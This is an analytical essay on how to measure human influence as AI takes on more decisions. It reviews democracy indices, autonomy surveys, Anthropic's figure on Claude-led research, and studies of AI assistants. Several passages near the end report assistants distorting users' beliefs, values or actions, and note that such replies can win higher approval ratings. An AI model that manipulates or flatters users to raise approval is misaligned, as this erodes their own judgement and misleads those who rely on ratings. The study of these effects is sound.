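An indicator can record who put something in (input), how the decision was made (throughput), or what came out (output). In a benefits office, claimants' letters are input, the rules for deciding a claim and the person or system that applies them are throughput, and the payments are output. These categories can overlap, as Schmidt acknowledges in a 2010 working paper with the same title as her article. A campaign group's work could count as input when the group raises its members' concerns with an institution, as throughput when it takes part in making the decision, and as output if its recommendation becomes policy. An indicator's designer can avoid this ambiguity by naming the event she counts, such as a letter, a meeting or a clause in a law.

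*Could people have changed it?* The answer should include who could have changed it and how many of them would have had to agree. Scharpf's comparison of courts and central banks shows why. In a national democracy, parliament can generally reverse an independent central bank's choices, or end its independence, by passing an ordinary law. When the European Court of Justice interprets the EU treaties, governments can reverse it only by amending the treaties, which takes unanimity and the approval of every national parliament, so a single country can block the change. This difference would remain even if the bank and the court were equally wise.

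If an unremovable steward would score well on an indicator, the indicator is probably measuring welfare, or something else a capable ruler can supply. Scoring well means scoring in the direction the designer considers good, which is low for a measure of how much AI does. A bad score isn't enough to show that the indicator measures human influence, because a removable steward may get the same score.

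*Does a high value require a human to have acted?* The act must bear on the decision, as voting, objecting and cancelling do, so answering a survey does not count. Election turnout meets this condition, whereas life expectancy can rise without any such act. If the answer is no, the indicator may still be useful if a drill or other evidence shows that people could use the power it records.

### Twelve candidates

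Some of the candidates come from people worried about disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the share of corporate decisions that AI makes, AI spending that nobody supervises, and the complexity of legislation. The website *Tracking AI Influence* collects metrics of AI systems' influence over important functions in the economy, culture and society. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a related figure in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. It reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The other candidates in the table are statistics that governments, companies or pollsters could collect.

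| Indicator | Position | Does it show whether people could have changed the decision? | Would an unremovable steward score well? | Does a good value need a human act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP | Output | No | Possibly | Yes, but only work |
| Share of corporate decisions made by AI | Throughput | No | Yes, if humans sign them | A signature is enough |
| Unsupervised AI spending | Throughput | Partly | Yes, if looking counts as supervising | A look may be enough |
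| Complexity of legislation | Output | No | Yes | No |
| AI's influence over social functions (*Tracking AI Influence*) | Mixed | No | No | Yes, but only work |
| Share of research that Claude "leads" (Anthropic) | Throughput | No | No | Yes, leading the work |
| Share of AI decisions that people override | Throughput | Only where they tried | No | Yes |
| Appeals per 1,000 decisions | Input | No | Possibly | Yes |
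| Election turnout | Input | No | Possibly | Yes |
| Trust in government | Output | No | Yes | No |
| Agreement between policy and opinion polls | Disputed | No | Yes | No |
| Share of decisions that people could reverse without the decision-maker's consent | Throughput | Yes | No | No |

As a warning sign, AI's share of GDP could miss the steward altogether. Suppose a region produces goods and services worth 50 billion a year, and its steward costs 100 million to run. If people still do most of the other work, the steward adds only 0.2 percentage points to AI's share of output while making every public decision. The share also depends on accounting choices, such as how much of a lawyer's output to attribute to the software that drafts her contracts.

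The complexity of legislation presumably matters because people cannot steer society through laws they do not understand. But a steward could write short, clear laws that nobody could amend, and legislators have produced unreadable tax codes without AI. A better indicator would be whether the legislators who vote on a bill can correctly predict its effects in a handful of cases.

Unsupervised AI spending comes closest to measuring human influence among the four indicators Kulveit and colleagues suggest, provided that "supervised" means a person could have stopped the payment. If it means only that a person was shown the payment, a company can improve its score by sending managers a monthly list that nobody reads. The indicator should also separate payments a manager can stop in advance from those she can only complain about later.

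*Tracking AI Influence* tracks the influence of AI, which does not by itself determine how much influence humans have. In a dictatorship with no computers, AI has no influence and most people have very little. If a parliament had AI draft all its bills but debated, amended and rejected them as it always had, AI's role would grow a great deal while the members lost little or no influence. The two quantities may well move in opposite directions over time, but establishing that requires measuring both.

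Trust in government is the candidate that most clearly fails to measure human influence. It can be high even if nobody has voted, objected or cancelled anything, and a steward that ran the hospitals well would probably earn a lot of it. That trust would even be reasonable, since trust is a judgement about how someone will use their power, not about whether people could take that power away.

Appeals and turnout count people's attempts to influence decisions, whether or not they succeed. A steward could hold an election every year for an advisory council and ignore the result. Adding the share of appeals that succeed helps, but that share, like the override rate, depends on how many decisions were wrong. Suppose people lodge 100 appeals a year and an independent tribunal corrects 40 errors. If the office then becomes more careful and the next 100 contested cases contain only five errors, the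 success rate falls from 40 to 5 per cent, even though the right of appeal is just as strong. It therefore makes sense to record whether the tribunal can bind the office separately from how often it rules against the office.

The share of decisions that people could reverse without the decision-maker's consent is the only candidate that directly concerns influence. It should be reported with the override rate, which records what happened when people tried to reverse decisions, because a legal right to do so can prove useless in practice.

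### When more AI means more influence

Adoption indicators, which measure how much people use AI and for what, are convenient because companies and statistical offices already collect them, but they cannot separate empowering uses from disempowering ones. To do that, *a few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests combining them with interviews of people who use AI in each sector. The post also suggests asking how well people can predict what a system will do. It contrasts an artist who can realise a particular vision with someone prompting a current AI system, whose work is more like choosing among its outputs. A commenter adds that a piano greatly extends what a composer can do, while editing raw sound waves is much less empowering even though it allows every possible sound.

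Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026), in *The Agentic Economy*, make a similar distinction for firms, which may use AI tools without delegating economically meaningful decisions to them. Their indicators include AI investment, the share of firms using AI and the number of industrial robots, and they acknowledge that these do not directly measure delegation. Measuring it would require comparable data from firms on which tasks AI performs and when humans override it, and such data do not yet exist worldwide. *The Agentic Economy* also says that to remain in charge, humans would have to keep responsibility for goals, limits, exceptions and the final override.

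Adoption figures are more useful when combined with a measure of reversibility. Suppose AI drafts 70 per cent of the diagnoses at each of two hospitals, Eastgate and Westgate. Eastgate's doctors can change any draft, and each ward works without the software once a month to stay in practice. Westgate's doctors can freely change drafts only in routine cases, which make up half of those the AI handles. In the rest, the insurer refuses to pay for any treatment that departs from the draft. The share of all diagnoses that AI drafts and doctors cannot in practice change is therefore 0 per cent at Eastgate (0.7 × 0) and 35 per cent at Westgate (0.7 × 0.5).

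Without the second factor, the adoption rate gives only an upper limit on lost influence. Anthropic's figure, which rose from less than 1 to 26 per cent, is an example. If supervisors can stop, redirect or redo any of the research that Claude leads, they have lost no influence through this rise and may have been able to pursue more of their own ideas. If they approve results they cannot check, up to 26 per cent of the work may be outside their control. To judge which case is closer to the truth, we would need to know how often supervisors changed a project's direction, whether they noticed planted errors, and whether staff could continue the work without the model.

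Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work, so a change in how those models judge could move this figure without any change in who leads. The humans in question are the company's employees, and even perfect supervision by them would give the public no say over what the company builds. The figure therefore could not indicate the influence of society as a whole.

### When policy matches what people want

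Political scientists disagree about whether responsiveness to preferences belongs under input, throughput or output. Scharpf makes it the core of input legitimacy. Schmidt also links it to input, but she places accountability under throughput, and accountability partly consists of officials responding to participants' demands. Werner and Snagovsky count agreement between a leader's policies and a voter's preferences as output. All three placements are defensible because responsiveness involves the whole decision, from demand to result.

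Schmidt's definition of input refers to responsiveness to citizens' concerns "as a result of participation by the people", but indicators often leave out the participation condition. Data on agreement between policies and polls measure whether policy matches public opinion, not whether participation caused the match, so they are an outcome indicator. Agreement can be high even when public opinion has no effect, as with the city steward that pursued health and ignored residents' wishes.

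Tracking how policy responds when opinion changes supplies some of the missing information. Suppose pollsters follow 200 issues for ten years, and the majority changes its mind on 40 of them. Policy then moves to the new majority's side on 24 of the 40, or 60 per cent. On the other 160 issues, where the majority view stays the same, policy changes on 16, or 10 per cent. The gap of 50 percentage points is a rough measure of how far policy follows opinion. If a steward ignored opinion, we would expect a gap close to zero.

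It would not be exactly zero, because events can move opinion and policy together. After a flood, people want higher river walls, and a steward that cared only about their safety would build them anyway. The cleanest evidence therefore comes from issues on which people change their minds without any new danger or shortage, such as whether shops should open on Sundays. Any one country will have few such issues, so the estimate will be uncertain.

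Even a reliable gap would measure only effective power, because a steward that chose to follow public opinion would produce a large gap too, whether or not people could force it to. The designer should therefore record three things separately for each policy area: how often policy agrees with opinion, which is an outcome; how far policy follows changes in opinion; and whether people could have forced the change if the government had refused.

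People often come to support a policy after living with it, as many smokers did with restaurant smoking bans, and this later support is no evidence that they influenced the policy. An analyst can handle this by counting only changes of opinion that came before the policy. Detecting influence becomes much harder if the system that makes policy also shapes opinion beforehand, because opinion would then change first, just as it would if people had influenced the policy.

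## Keeping results out of an index: the experience of democracy measurement

Political scientists have tried to measure democracy since the 1950s, and they still disagree about whether good results belong in the score. *Why Choice Matters* (Giebler, Ruth and Tanneberg, 2018) explains that early measures often failed to separate the properties of democracy from its consequences. This failure, along with loosely chosen indicators and patchy data, led to contradictory findings on basic questions such as how democracy relates to economic inequality. Anyone trying to keep welfare out of an index of human influence will face the same difficulty, and democracy researchers have already tried most of the obvious solutions.

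### Thin and thick definitions

Thin definitions of democracy cover elections and little else. In the classic one, from 1942, the economist Joseph Schumpeter defined democracy as an arrangement for selecting political leaders through a competitive struggle for votes. The political scientist Adam Przeworski and his colleagues define it as a regime in which contested elections decide who governs. Ingham and Wiens (2020), in *Defining ‘democracy’*, note that these writers meant to replace the traditional idea of rule by the people rather than make it more precise.

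Robert Dahl's conception of democracy is somewhat more demanding. His ideal was a government that keeps responding to the preferences of its citizens, considered as political equals, and he called actual regimes that come reasonably close polyarchies. They need open competition for office, a wide right to vote, and enough freedom of speech and association to make the competition real.

Thick definitions add other properties, such as equality between social groups, participation beyond voting, or effective government. Some even include economic growth and a fair distribution of income, according to the National Research Council's *Measuring Democracy*, a review for the American aid agency USAID.

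Different definitions of democracy can date its start in the same country more than a century apart. The National Research Council observes that, on a thin definition, the United States became a democracy in 1796, with its first contested multiparty election. The date is 1865 if democracy rules out slavery, 1920 if women must have the vote, and 1965 if African Americans in the southern states must have it too. Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2017) point out in *V-Dem Comparisons and Contrasts with Other Measurement Projects* that the widely used Polity2 index rates the country as fully democratic throughout the twentieth century.

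An index of human influence needs the thicker definition here. In 1900, women could not vote for president in most American states, which is a fact about who had influence rather than how well the government performed. A thicker definition becomes a problem when it adds outcomes such as economic growth or efficient public services, which a ruler can supply to people who have no say.

### What the indices contain

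Przeworski and his colleagues built a dichotomous measure, which classes each country in each year as a democracy or not. According to the National Research Council's summary, a country qualifies if its national leadership has changed through multiparty elections. The rule takes no account of income, health or public services, so the unremovable steward would fail it, as it should. But the removable steward could fail too, because the rule requires that power has actually changed hands. Botswana was a real case of this. The same party won every multiparty election for decades until voters removed it in 2024, and Ingham and Wiens use the country as an example of a borderline case that a minimal definition can exclude.

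The V-Dem project publishes several indices based on the judgments of thousands of country experts. Its electoral index is close to Dahl's concept of polyarchy and combines the right to vote, elected officials, clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression. According to the encyclopedia entry *V-Dem Democracy Indices*, the egalitarian index also measures how equally social groups share resources, power and freedoms. For this index, the experts judge, among other things, whether everyone gets basic schooling and health care good enough to let them exercise their rights as citizens.

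The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU) scores 167 countries and territories on 60 indicators in five categories. One category, "functioning of government", mixes influence with results. Scores can therefore rise without voters gaining more say, as two recent changes show. EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026) reports that Denmark climbed from seventh to third place because the public had more confidence in how its government functioned, partly because it had handled a stand-off with the United States over Greenland well. In western Europe as a whole, scores rose slightly because people trusted political parties a little more once their economies had stabilised after the cost of living crisis.

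The American score in the same category fell from 6.43 to 5.71 in 2025. Because the overall score is the average of the five categories, this 0.72-point drop accounts for about 0.14 of the 0.2 points the country lost overall. Some of EIU's reasons concern influence, such as large cuts to federal programmes made with almost no public debate and directed by someone who was neither elected nor confirmed. Others concern results, such as agencies that struggled to do their work with fewer staff. The category score alone does not show how much each kind of reason contributed.

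Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, has included items even further from the core of democracy. Coppedge and colleagues give the absence of widespread violent crime and the distribution of profits from state enterprises as examples. A steward that people could not remove would still score well on the crime item if it had a good police force.

International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation in Stockholm, takes a different approach by scoring each attribute of democracy separately. Its data are broad, and the sources in its *GSoD Indices Codebook* (2026) include figures on health, income inequality and food. But according to Hudson's *How to measure democracy*, it never combines its scores for attributes such as representative government and impartial administration into one number or ranking. Someone interested only in influence can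 therefore use just the attributes that concern it.

### Belarus on two scales

The clearest gaps between a thin and a thick measure appear in the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026*, which ranks 179 countries for 2025. The table compares the electoral index with the egalitarian component, which V-Dem adds to the electoral index to get its egalitarian index. The last column, which does not come from V-Dem, shows what a careless designer would get by averaging the two.

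| Country | Electoral index (rank) | Egalitarian component (rank) | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarus | 0.16 (155th) | 0.77 (44th) | 0.47 |
| Singapore | 0.43 (97th) | 0.79 (36th) | 0.61 |
| Paraguay | 0.58 (75th) | 0.29 (158th) | 0.44 |
| Ecuador | 0.61 (70th) | 0.33 (153rd) | 0.47 |
| United States | 0.74 (47th) | 0.57 (94th) | 0.66 |

Belarus ranks 111 places higher on the egalitarian component than on the electoral index. Its electoral score is low because its people cannot remove their government in a clean election or organise freely against it. Its egalitarian score is probably high in large part because the state provides schooling and health care to nearly everyone. The component's treatment of freedom may also raise the score, because it compares groups with one another and counts rich and poor as equal if they are equally unable to oppose the government.

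The plain average puts Belarus level with Ecuador and above Paraguay, which EIU moved up from "hybrid regime" to "flawed democracy" in the same year. V-Dem avoids the worst of this problem because its own formula gives equality less weight where elections are weak, and it publishes the components so that anyone can see what produced a score. But a steward that nobody could remove, and that educated and treated everybody equally well, could still score near the top of the egalitarian component.

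A thick index can also lower a country's rank for reasons that have little to do with results. EIU's *Democracy Index 2024* (2025) gave Estonia a perfect 10 for its electoral process but ranked it joint 21st overall, with a score of 8.13. Political participation accounted for 0.67 of the 1.87 points it lost, political culture for 0.62, and functioning of government and civil liberties for about 0.29 each. Participation is at least partly a matter of influence, so a designer has to go through a thick index item by item to decide whether it suits her purpose.

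### Why leave results out

Brad Taylor argues for keeping policy results out of the definition of democracy in *Defining Democracy Through Thick and Thin* (2013), an opinion piece published by FEE, an American libertarian organisation. He distinguishes the rules of a political system, the way people compete within those rules, and the policies that come out. If the definition of democracy includes good policies, he argues, researchers who find that democracies perform well have biased the result, because they have already excluded the countries that perform badly.

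Suppose a country scores 8 out of 10 for its elections and 4 for the effectiveness of its government, so an index that averages them gives it 6. A new training programme for officials then raises effectiveness to 8, which raises the index to 8, and cuts the average wait for an operation from 30 weeks to 10. A researcher using the index would find that democracy had increased and waiting times had fallen, although the elections had not changed.

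A similar problem may affect EIU's finding that high democracy scores correlate strongly with low operating risk for businesses. A capable civil service raises a country's democracy score and presumably also makes it a safer place to run a business, so the two would be somewhat correlated even if elections made no difference to firms. China and the Gulf states, which EIU lists as exceptions, combine low risk with little democracy.

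Researchers on the quality of government have had a similar dispute. The National Research Council notes that many scholars see good governance as a likely result of democracy, while many aid donors treat it as a component of democracy. In 2008 Bo Rothstein and Jan Teorell proposed defining the quality of government as impartiality, meaning that officials applying a law or policy should consider only those facts about a person that the law or policy tells them to consider. This standard applies to how officials exercise power and leaves open whether the policies are good. Rothstein and Teorell objected to defining good government as whatever helps the economy grow, because the claim that good government helps the economy grow would then be true by definition.

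Francis Fukuyama argued in 2013 against measuring governance by its outputs. Pupils' results, for example, depend on their families and friends as well as their schools, so a government can get credit or blame for results it did not cause. He also wanted outputs to remain something that the quality of government could explain. He preferred to measure the state's capacity, such as its resources and the training of its officials, and how far officials can work without politicians directing every detail.

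The arguments of Rothstein, Teorell and Fukuyama apply directly to an index of influence, but their measures don't. Those measures assess how well a state is built to govern, and a state can be well built without its people having any way to direct it. An AI system that applied every rule identically to everyone would be more impartial than any human office. It would also have enormous capacity and, if nobody could overrule it, complete autonomy.

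### What a thin index gets wrong

Taylor applies his argument to thin definitions too. Electoral competition is itself a result, because it depends on what politicians and voters do under the rules and cannot be decreed. His example is Venezuela, which has had democratic institutions since 1958. Its score on the Polity index dropped as Hugo Chávez limited competition, and the country eventually stopped counting as a democracy. Taylor argues that this reclassification obscures a failure of democratic institutions by labeling it autocracy, and that researchers should define systems by their formal rules alone.

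That approach would suit someone studying what happens after a country adopts elections. It would measure influence poorly, because people living under good rules that no longer work have little influence, like the board that cannot in practice overrule its AI systems. Taylor is right that competition is a result, but unlike a short hospital queue, it consists in people being able to change who governs. An index of influence should separate facts about what people can change from facts about how well they live, wherever either kind comes in a chain of causes.

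Recording the formal rules in a separate column is still useful. If a parliament gives patients the right to have a doctor overturn an AI system's diagnosis, a researcher can then check whether the right increased the number of diagnoses that patients could get overturned in practice.

Another weakness of thin indices is that contested elections are not the same as popular control. Ingham and Wiens show how equating the two can mislead even careful researchers. Przeworski and his colleagues compared countries with and without contested elections, found no difference in how much they invested, and concluded that the evidence did not support the claim that democracy deters investment. But the writers they were answering had worried that workers would gain more influence over economic policy through unions and labour parties, and two of those writers' articles did not mention elections at all.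 The finding bears on their worry only if elections affect investment through the influence they give workers.

Even if elections and popular control were perfectly correlated, a study of elections could misjudge the effect of popular control on investment. Elections might encourage investment directly, for example by making changes of government more orderly, while popular control discouraged it. The study could then find no effect, or even a positive one. A designer who uses an electoral index as a stand-in for human influence takes the same risk.

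Elections can decide nothing if an army, a foreign creditor or an AI system makes the decisions afterwards. Some definitions of democracy therefore require that elected governments can rule without interference from unelected bodies. The EIU index covers this under "functioning of government", so a designer who deleted that whole category to remove welfare would also lose one of its most useful questions. It would be better to keep the items on whether elected representatives decide policy and whether outsiders can see how they do so, and drop those on public confidence and administrative skill.

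Elections also happen only every few years. V-Dem's experts reassess the items on elections only in election years, and the V-Dem Institute says this limited how far the American score could fall in 2025. That year, the American score for how well the legislature constrains the executive fell from 0.86 to 0.61, because the experts judged that Congress had become much less likely to question or investigate the president's administration. If a government handed its budget to an AI system a month after an election, an index of elections might not reflect the change for years.

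The hardest objection to excluding results from an index is that people need certain material things before they can take part as equals. Someone who cannot read may be unable to use a ballot paper or understand a letter refusing her a benefit. International IDEA defines democracy as popular control and equality in exercising that control, as Hudson explains, and it is difficult to see how an index could cover that equality while ignoring schooling. V-Dem tries to respect this by asking only whether schooling and health care are good enough for people to exercise their rights. But Belarus still gets a high egalitarian score, even though its people lack many of the rights that schooling would help them exercise.

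### Separating conditions from results

Schooling both improves people's lives and helps them take part in decisions, so a designer has to decide how much of it to count. She can ask whether people who lost schooling would also lose the ability to change decisions, even if every law stayed the same. If so, schooling is a condition of influence, and she should count it only up to the point where more of it stops adding to their influence. Because of Pettit's worry about favour, she should also check that people would keep it if they used it against whoever provides it.

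Conditions such as health and education should never raise a score on their own. Everyone under the unremovable steward may be healthy and highly educated without this changing any decision. A designer should therefore use conditions only to lower the score for influence that people have on paper but cannot use. For income, education and access to information, she should count only part of each.

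| Item | Count as a condition | Leave out as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Share of adults who can afford to vote, organise and appeal | Average income |
| Education | Share of adults who can understand a decision and object to it; number of specialists who could take over from a system | Average exam results, graduates' earnings |
| Access to information | Share of decisions whose records people can get from an independent source | Number of phones, speed of connections |

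Suppose a region of a million adults votes on a working day, and 150,000 of them cannot afford to lose the pay. The condition holds for 85 per cent of adults. If a few successful firms double the region's average income, the figure remains 85 per cent. If the region moves voting to a Sunday, when these people are free, the figure rises to 100 per cent although nobody's income has changed, so the indicator is not measuring income.

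Income also affects influence because rich people can buy politicians' attention. Inequality is a crude measure of this, since two equally unequal countries can have very different limits on political donations. Records of who funds campaigns and whom ministers meet are more direct evidence. For state payments, an index should also record whether they depend on political favour. A generous monthly income gives people time to organise, but if the system that pays it can cut off anyone who joins a protest, it may leave them with less influence than a smaller wage from an employer who doesn't care whether they protest.

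The level of education people need can change even when their schooling does not. Suppose 90 per cent of adults can follow the published reasons for their town's budget. The town then adopts an AI system whose reasons only people trained in statistics can follow, and the figure drops to 5 per cent. Exam results are the same as before, but most people can no longer tell what they would be objecting to. An index with a fixed schooling threshold would miss this, so the designer has to base the threshold on the decisions people face and test it again when those decisions change.

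Some educational conditions apply to the group and not to each person. If a region needs 2,000 experts in hospital administration to be able to dismiss its steward and has trained only 500, it fails the condition, however many people have degrees in other subjects.

Access to information is the easiest of the three to justify, because people cannot object to a decision they never hear about. But the number of phones and the speed of connections mostly show how rich a country is. In September 2025 Nepal's government banned 26 social media platforms, which set off a national uprising among young people already angry about corruption and nepotism. EIU counts Nepal among the countries where protests forced a change of government. The access Nepalis had in August would have scored well on a count of accounts or connections, but the government could remove it by decree. A steward that published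 all its records on its own website would have the same weakness, because people would depend on it to keep publishing and could not check the records against anything else.

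## Measuring agency and satisfaction in people

Laws and voting records show what people are entitled to change, but to find out whether a particular woman can change anything in her own home or town, researchers usually ask her. Development researchers have the most practice at this, because they want to know whether women in poor countries gain power as incomes and schooling improve. To test that, they need a measure of power that doesn't already include income or schooling.

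Vaz, Pratley and Alkire (2016), in *Measuring Women's Autonomy in Chad Using the Relative Autonomy Index*, list education, assets, employment and control over income as common stand-ins for women's agency. They object that these may represent agency badly, and may also cause the good results that researchers credit to agency. The economist Naila Kabeer warned in 1999 against inferring empowerment from good results unless women's own choices brought them about. Children's health, for example, may improve only because mothers have become better at caring for them, a role the mothers were never free to refuse.

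### Who decides, and why

A more direct method is to ask who decides. In the Demographic and Health Surveys, a set of national household surveys, interviewers ask a woman whether she, she and her partner together, or someone else decides about her earnings, her health care and her visits to relatives. Her answers don't show whether she wants to decide. Vaz and her co-authors point out that a woman in Chad might not care about large household purchases and might freely leave them to others. Questions like these also miss people such as Anna the protester, because, as Alkire observes, existing measures mostly concern a person's own affairs and neglect what that person does for others.

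The psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci explain agency in terms of people's motives. In their self-determination theory, a person acts autonomously when she endorses what she is doing, and her behavior is controlled when she acts because of outside pressure or a wish to please others. For example, her exercise is controlled if she does it because her partner would otherwise be upset or her friends would think poorly of her, and autonomous if she does it because she cares about her health or enjoys it.

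Alkire and others turned this theory into the relative autonomy index, a survey measure for poor countries. *Measuring Autonomy* (Vaz, Alkire and colleagues, 2019) used the version below in rural Bangladesh. For a given area of life, respondents rated each reason for their actions from 1 (never true) to 4 (always true).

| Type of motive | Reason that respondents rated | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| External | To avoid punishment or gain a reward | −2 |
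| Introjected | To avoid blame, or so that others speak well of them | −1 |
| Autonomous | Their own values or interests | +3 |

Researchers multiply each rating by its weight and add the results, which gives a score between −9 and +9. Vaz, Pratley and Alkire illustrate this with Miriam, who finds her factory job dangerous and boring but works there for the salary and because her family pushed her to. She rates the external reason 4, the introjected reason 3 and the autonomous reason 1, so her score is −8 − 3 + 3 = −8. Other versions of the index use several statements for each motive. EMERGE, a collection of empowerment measures at the University of California San Diego, includes the statement "Because that is what other people tell me to do".

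Because the weights add up to zero, people who agree with everything don't get inflated scores. A respondent who rates all three reasons 4 scores 0, but so does one who rates all three 1. Miriam's case suggests that welfare can also affect the score. Working for a salary counts as external motivation, so a poor woman who needs her wage will tend to score lower for employment than a rich one who works for pleasure.

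### What the surveys found

Alkire, in *Measuring Agency*, tested an early version of the index on 220 people in the Indian state of Kerala, asking about education, health, employment, mobility, household duties and taking part in groups. She reports that it performed relatively well after allowing for some weaknesses in the questions. She chose the respondents deliberately, not at random, and calls the findings very preliminary.

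The Bangladesh study is much larger, using a 2011 and 2012 survey of 5,500 rural households. The survey covered 13 areas of decision-making, from choosing crops to family planning and expressing religious faith. Vaz and colleagues conclude that age, education and income are all unsuitable proxies for autonomy. So in cases like Miriam's, the effect of income does not seem to dominate the index.

External and autonomous motives lie at opposite ends of the scale, so the theory predicts that answers about them should have little to do with each other. This was true among men, but among women these two were the most strongly related of the three motives. One possible reason is that many women valued duties that others would punish them for abandoning. An earlier version of the paper, also called *Measuring autonomy*, reports mixed evidence on whether the index captures the concept.

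The Chad study draws on a 2012 national survey of 6,232 women and 3,365 men. Women's motives were on average less autonomous than men's. *Measuring women's autonomy in Chad*, a summary from OPHI, the Oxford institute that Alkire directs, reports that autonomy correlated weakly with psychological well-being and negatively with overall life satisfaction and happiness, so using satisfaction as a proxy for autonomy in Chad would have got the direction wrong.

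Autonomy also seemed to have drawbacks for women in a village in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. *Constructing validity for capabilities-related indicators* covers a random sample of 136 women there. It reports that those who ranked high on resources ranked lower on empowerment, and describes signs of social exclusion among the more autonomous women.

The Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index combines the questions on motives with questions about who makes farming decisions, community leadership and how women spend their time. Its designers class a woman as disempowered if the weighted count of areas in which she falls short is too high. According to Vaz, Pratley and Alkire, pilot surveys in Uganda, Bangladesh and Guatemala found that no personal or household characteristic, including education and wealth, was strongly linked to empowerment in all three countries. An index of influence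 would need to treat the time questions with care, because if a shorter working day counts as empowerment, a steward could raise the score by shortening everyone's hours.

These results are encouraging for measuring agency separately from welfare, but most of them come from Alkire and a few co-authors. A weak link with income also proves little by itself, because random numbers would have no link with income either. Measures of agency do not agree closely with one another. Vaz and colleagues cite a study by Kishor and Subaiya of 23 empowerment indicators, which found that the indicators related differently to education, employment and other characteristics, and that no single one was adequate.

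Average autonomy scores can also mislead because they leave out people who take no part in decisions. In Bangladesh, people gave their motives only for areas in which they took part in decisions, and only 636 individuals took part in all 13 areas. Suppose 800 of a town's 1,000 adults help to decide its budget, with an average autonomy score of 3. Ten years later, an AI system does most of the work, and only the 200 keenest residents still take part, with an average score of 6. The average has doubled, but the number of people with a say has fallen by three quarters. A researcher therefore has to report the number of people who take part alongside their average score.

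The Chad survey partly avoids this, because interviewers also asked people why they did not have a job, make major purchases or join groups. Scores were much lower for not doing these things than for doing them, which suggests that many people were staying out for reasons they did not endorse. Under an AI steward, the same questions could help distinguish residents who avoid public decisions out of fear from those who are not interested. But a resident who was perfectly content to leave everything to the steward would score +9, whether or not anyone could remove it. She would score low on a question about who decides, even if the steward were removable and she had chosen to delegate.

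### Approval ratings and conversations with an AI assistant

Conversations with AI assistants provide evidence about people that does not depend on survey answers. *Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma and three colleagues, analyses 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. Two of the three colleagues also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

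Sharma and his co-authors call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland, press her into ranking economic needs above the nature she cares about, or draft a public comment for her that misstates her position.

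In the last case she could still have written her own comment. They count her as disempowered anyway because their definition concerns outcomes rather than capacities, whereas human influence is a capacity. They also argue that a prisoner can be empowered within his situation if he understands it and acts from his own values. By that reasoning, people ruled by a steward they cannot remove could be empowered too. The definition does capture a condition for influence, since a vote or a public comment carries someone's influence only if it expresses what she thinks.

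Two Anthropic models classified the conversations. The smaller, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out those with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. The larger, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of the three kinds of distortion. These ratings measure the *potential* for disempowerment, because a transcript rarely shows what a person values. For example, the potential is severe when a user hands over many decisions across different parts of life. When the potential was at least moderate, Opus also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user expressing regret about sending a message that the assistant wrote.

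| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe potential for distorted value judgements, and for distorted actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% each |
| Signs that a user's beliefs had become distorted | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
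| The same, in conversations about software development | Below 1% |

At 100 million conversations a day, the rate in the first row would mean about 76,000 severe cases daily. The figures for actual harm are probably too low, since people who regret something may not return to tell the assistant. The ratings are also rough. Over 95 per cent fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has four levels, so a one-level difference could mean that Opus rated a severe case as moderate, or a moderate one as mild.

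Sharma and colleagues studied another sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs up more often than average. Approval was also above average when users had already adopted false beliefs. It was well below average when they had acted against their values or accepted value judgements that were not theirs, and in those cases the signs of harm often included regret.

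Approval seems to have fallen only when people noticed what had happened. An indicator of influence has to work even when people don't notice, so approval ratings are a poor choice. They measure satisfaction, and a system could raise them by telling people what they want to hear while those people's votes and letters expressed less and less of their own thinking.

The study does not show that approval generally rises as influence falls. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply. Some people may like to defer, as Sharma and his co-authors acknowledge, and a person who knowingly leaves a choice to an adviser has not necessarily lost anything. A thumbs up does not show whether the user deferred knowingly. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose during the year, but this may partly reflect changes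 in who used the assistant and who chose to rate it.

Developers use ratings of this kind to train preference models, which predict the replies people will like and are then used to train assistants. When a standard preference model was used to choose replies to 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies, such replies became neither less frequent nor substantially more frequent.

### Testing the assistant

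In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) test how AI assistants behave and do not study their users. They define human agency as a person's capacity to shape their future deliberately by acting in their environment, and they measure six behaviours that they think support it. For each behaviour, a language model wrote thousands of messages from imaginary users, and the researchers kept 500 varied ones. Another model, OpenAI's o3, marked the assistants' replies, starting from 10 points and making deductions. For example, when a student wants help without being told the answer, o3 deducts 7 points for giving the answer and 4 for failing to ask guiding questions.

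| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average of 25 models |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for crucial information that the user left out | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Accepting a user's unusual value and helping them act on it | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Pointing out a false statement without a request to check it | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaving a major life decision to a user who wants the assistant to make it | 39.2% |
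| Encourage learning | Guiding a student without giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to become the user's partner or professional adviser | 33.0% |

The test of value manipulation comes closest to separating influence from welfare. For example, an imaginary user who cares a great deal about palindromes might have to choose between an option that fits this value and one that pays more. An assistant that steers the user towards the money loses points, even though most people would think the money better for the user. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest of any developer on this test, at 25.1 per cent, so an overall average alone would not show the result that matters most here.

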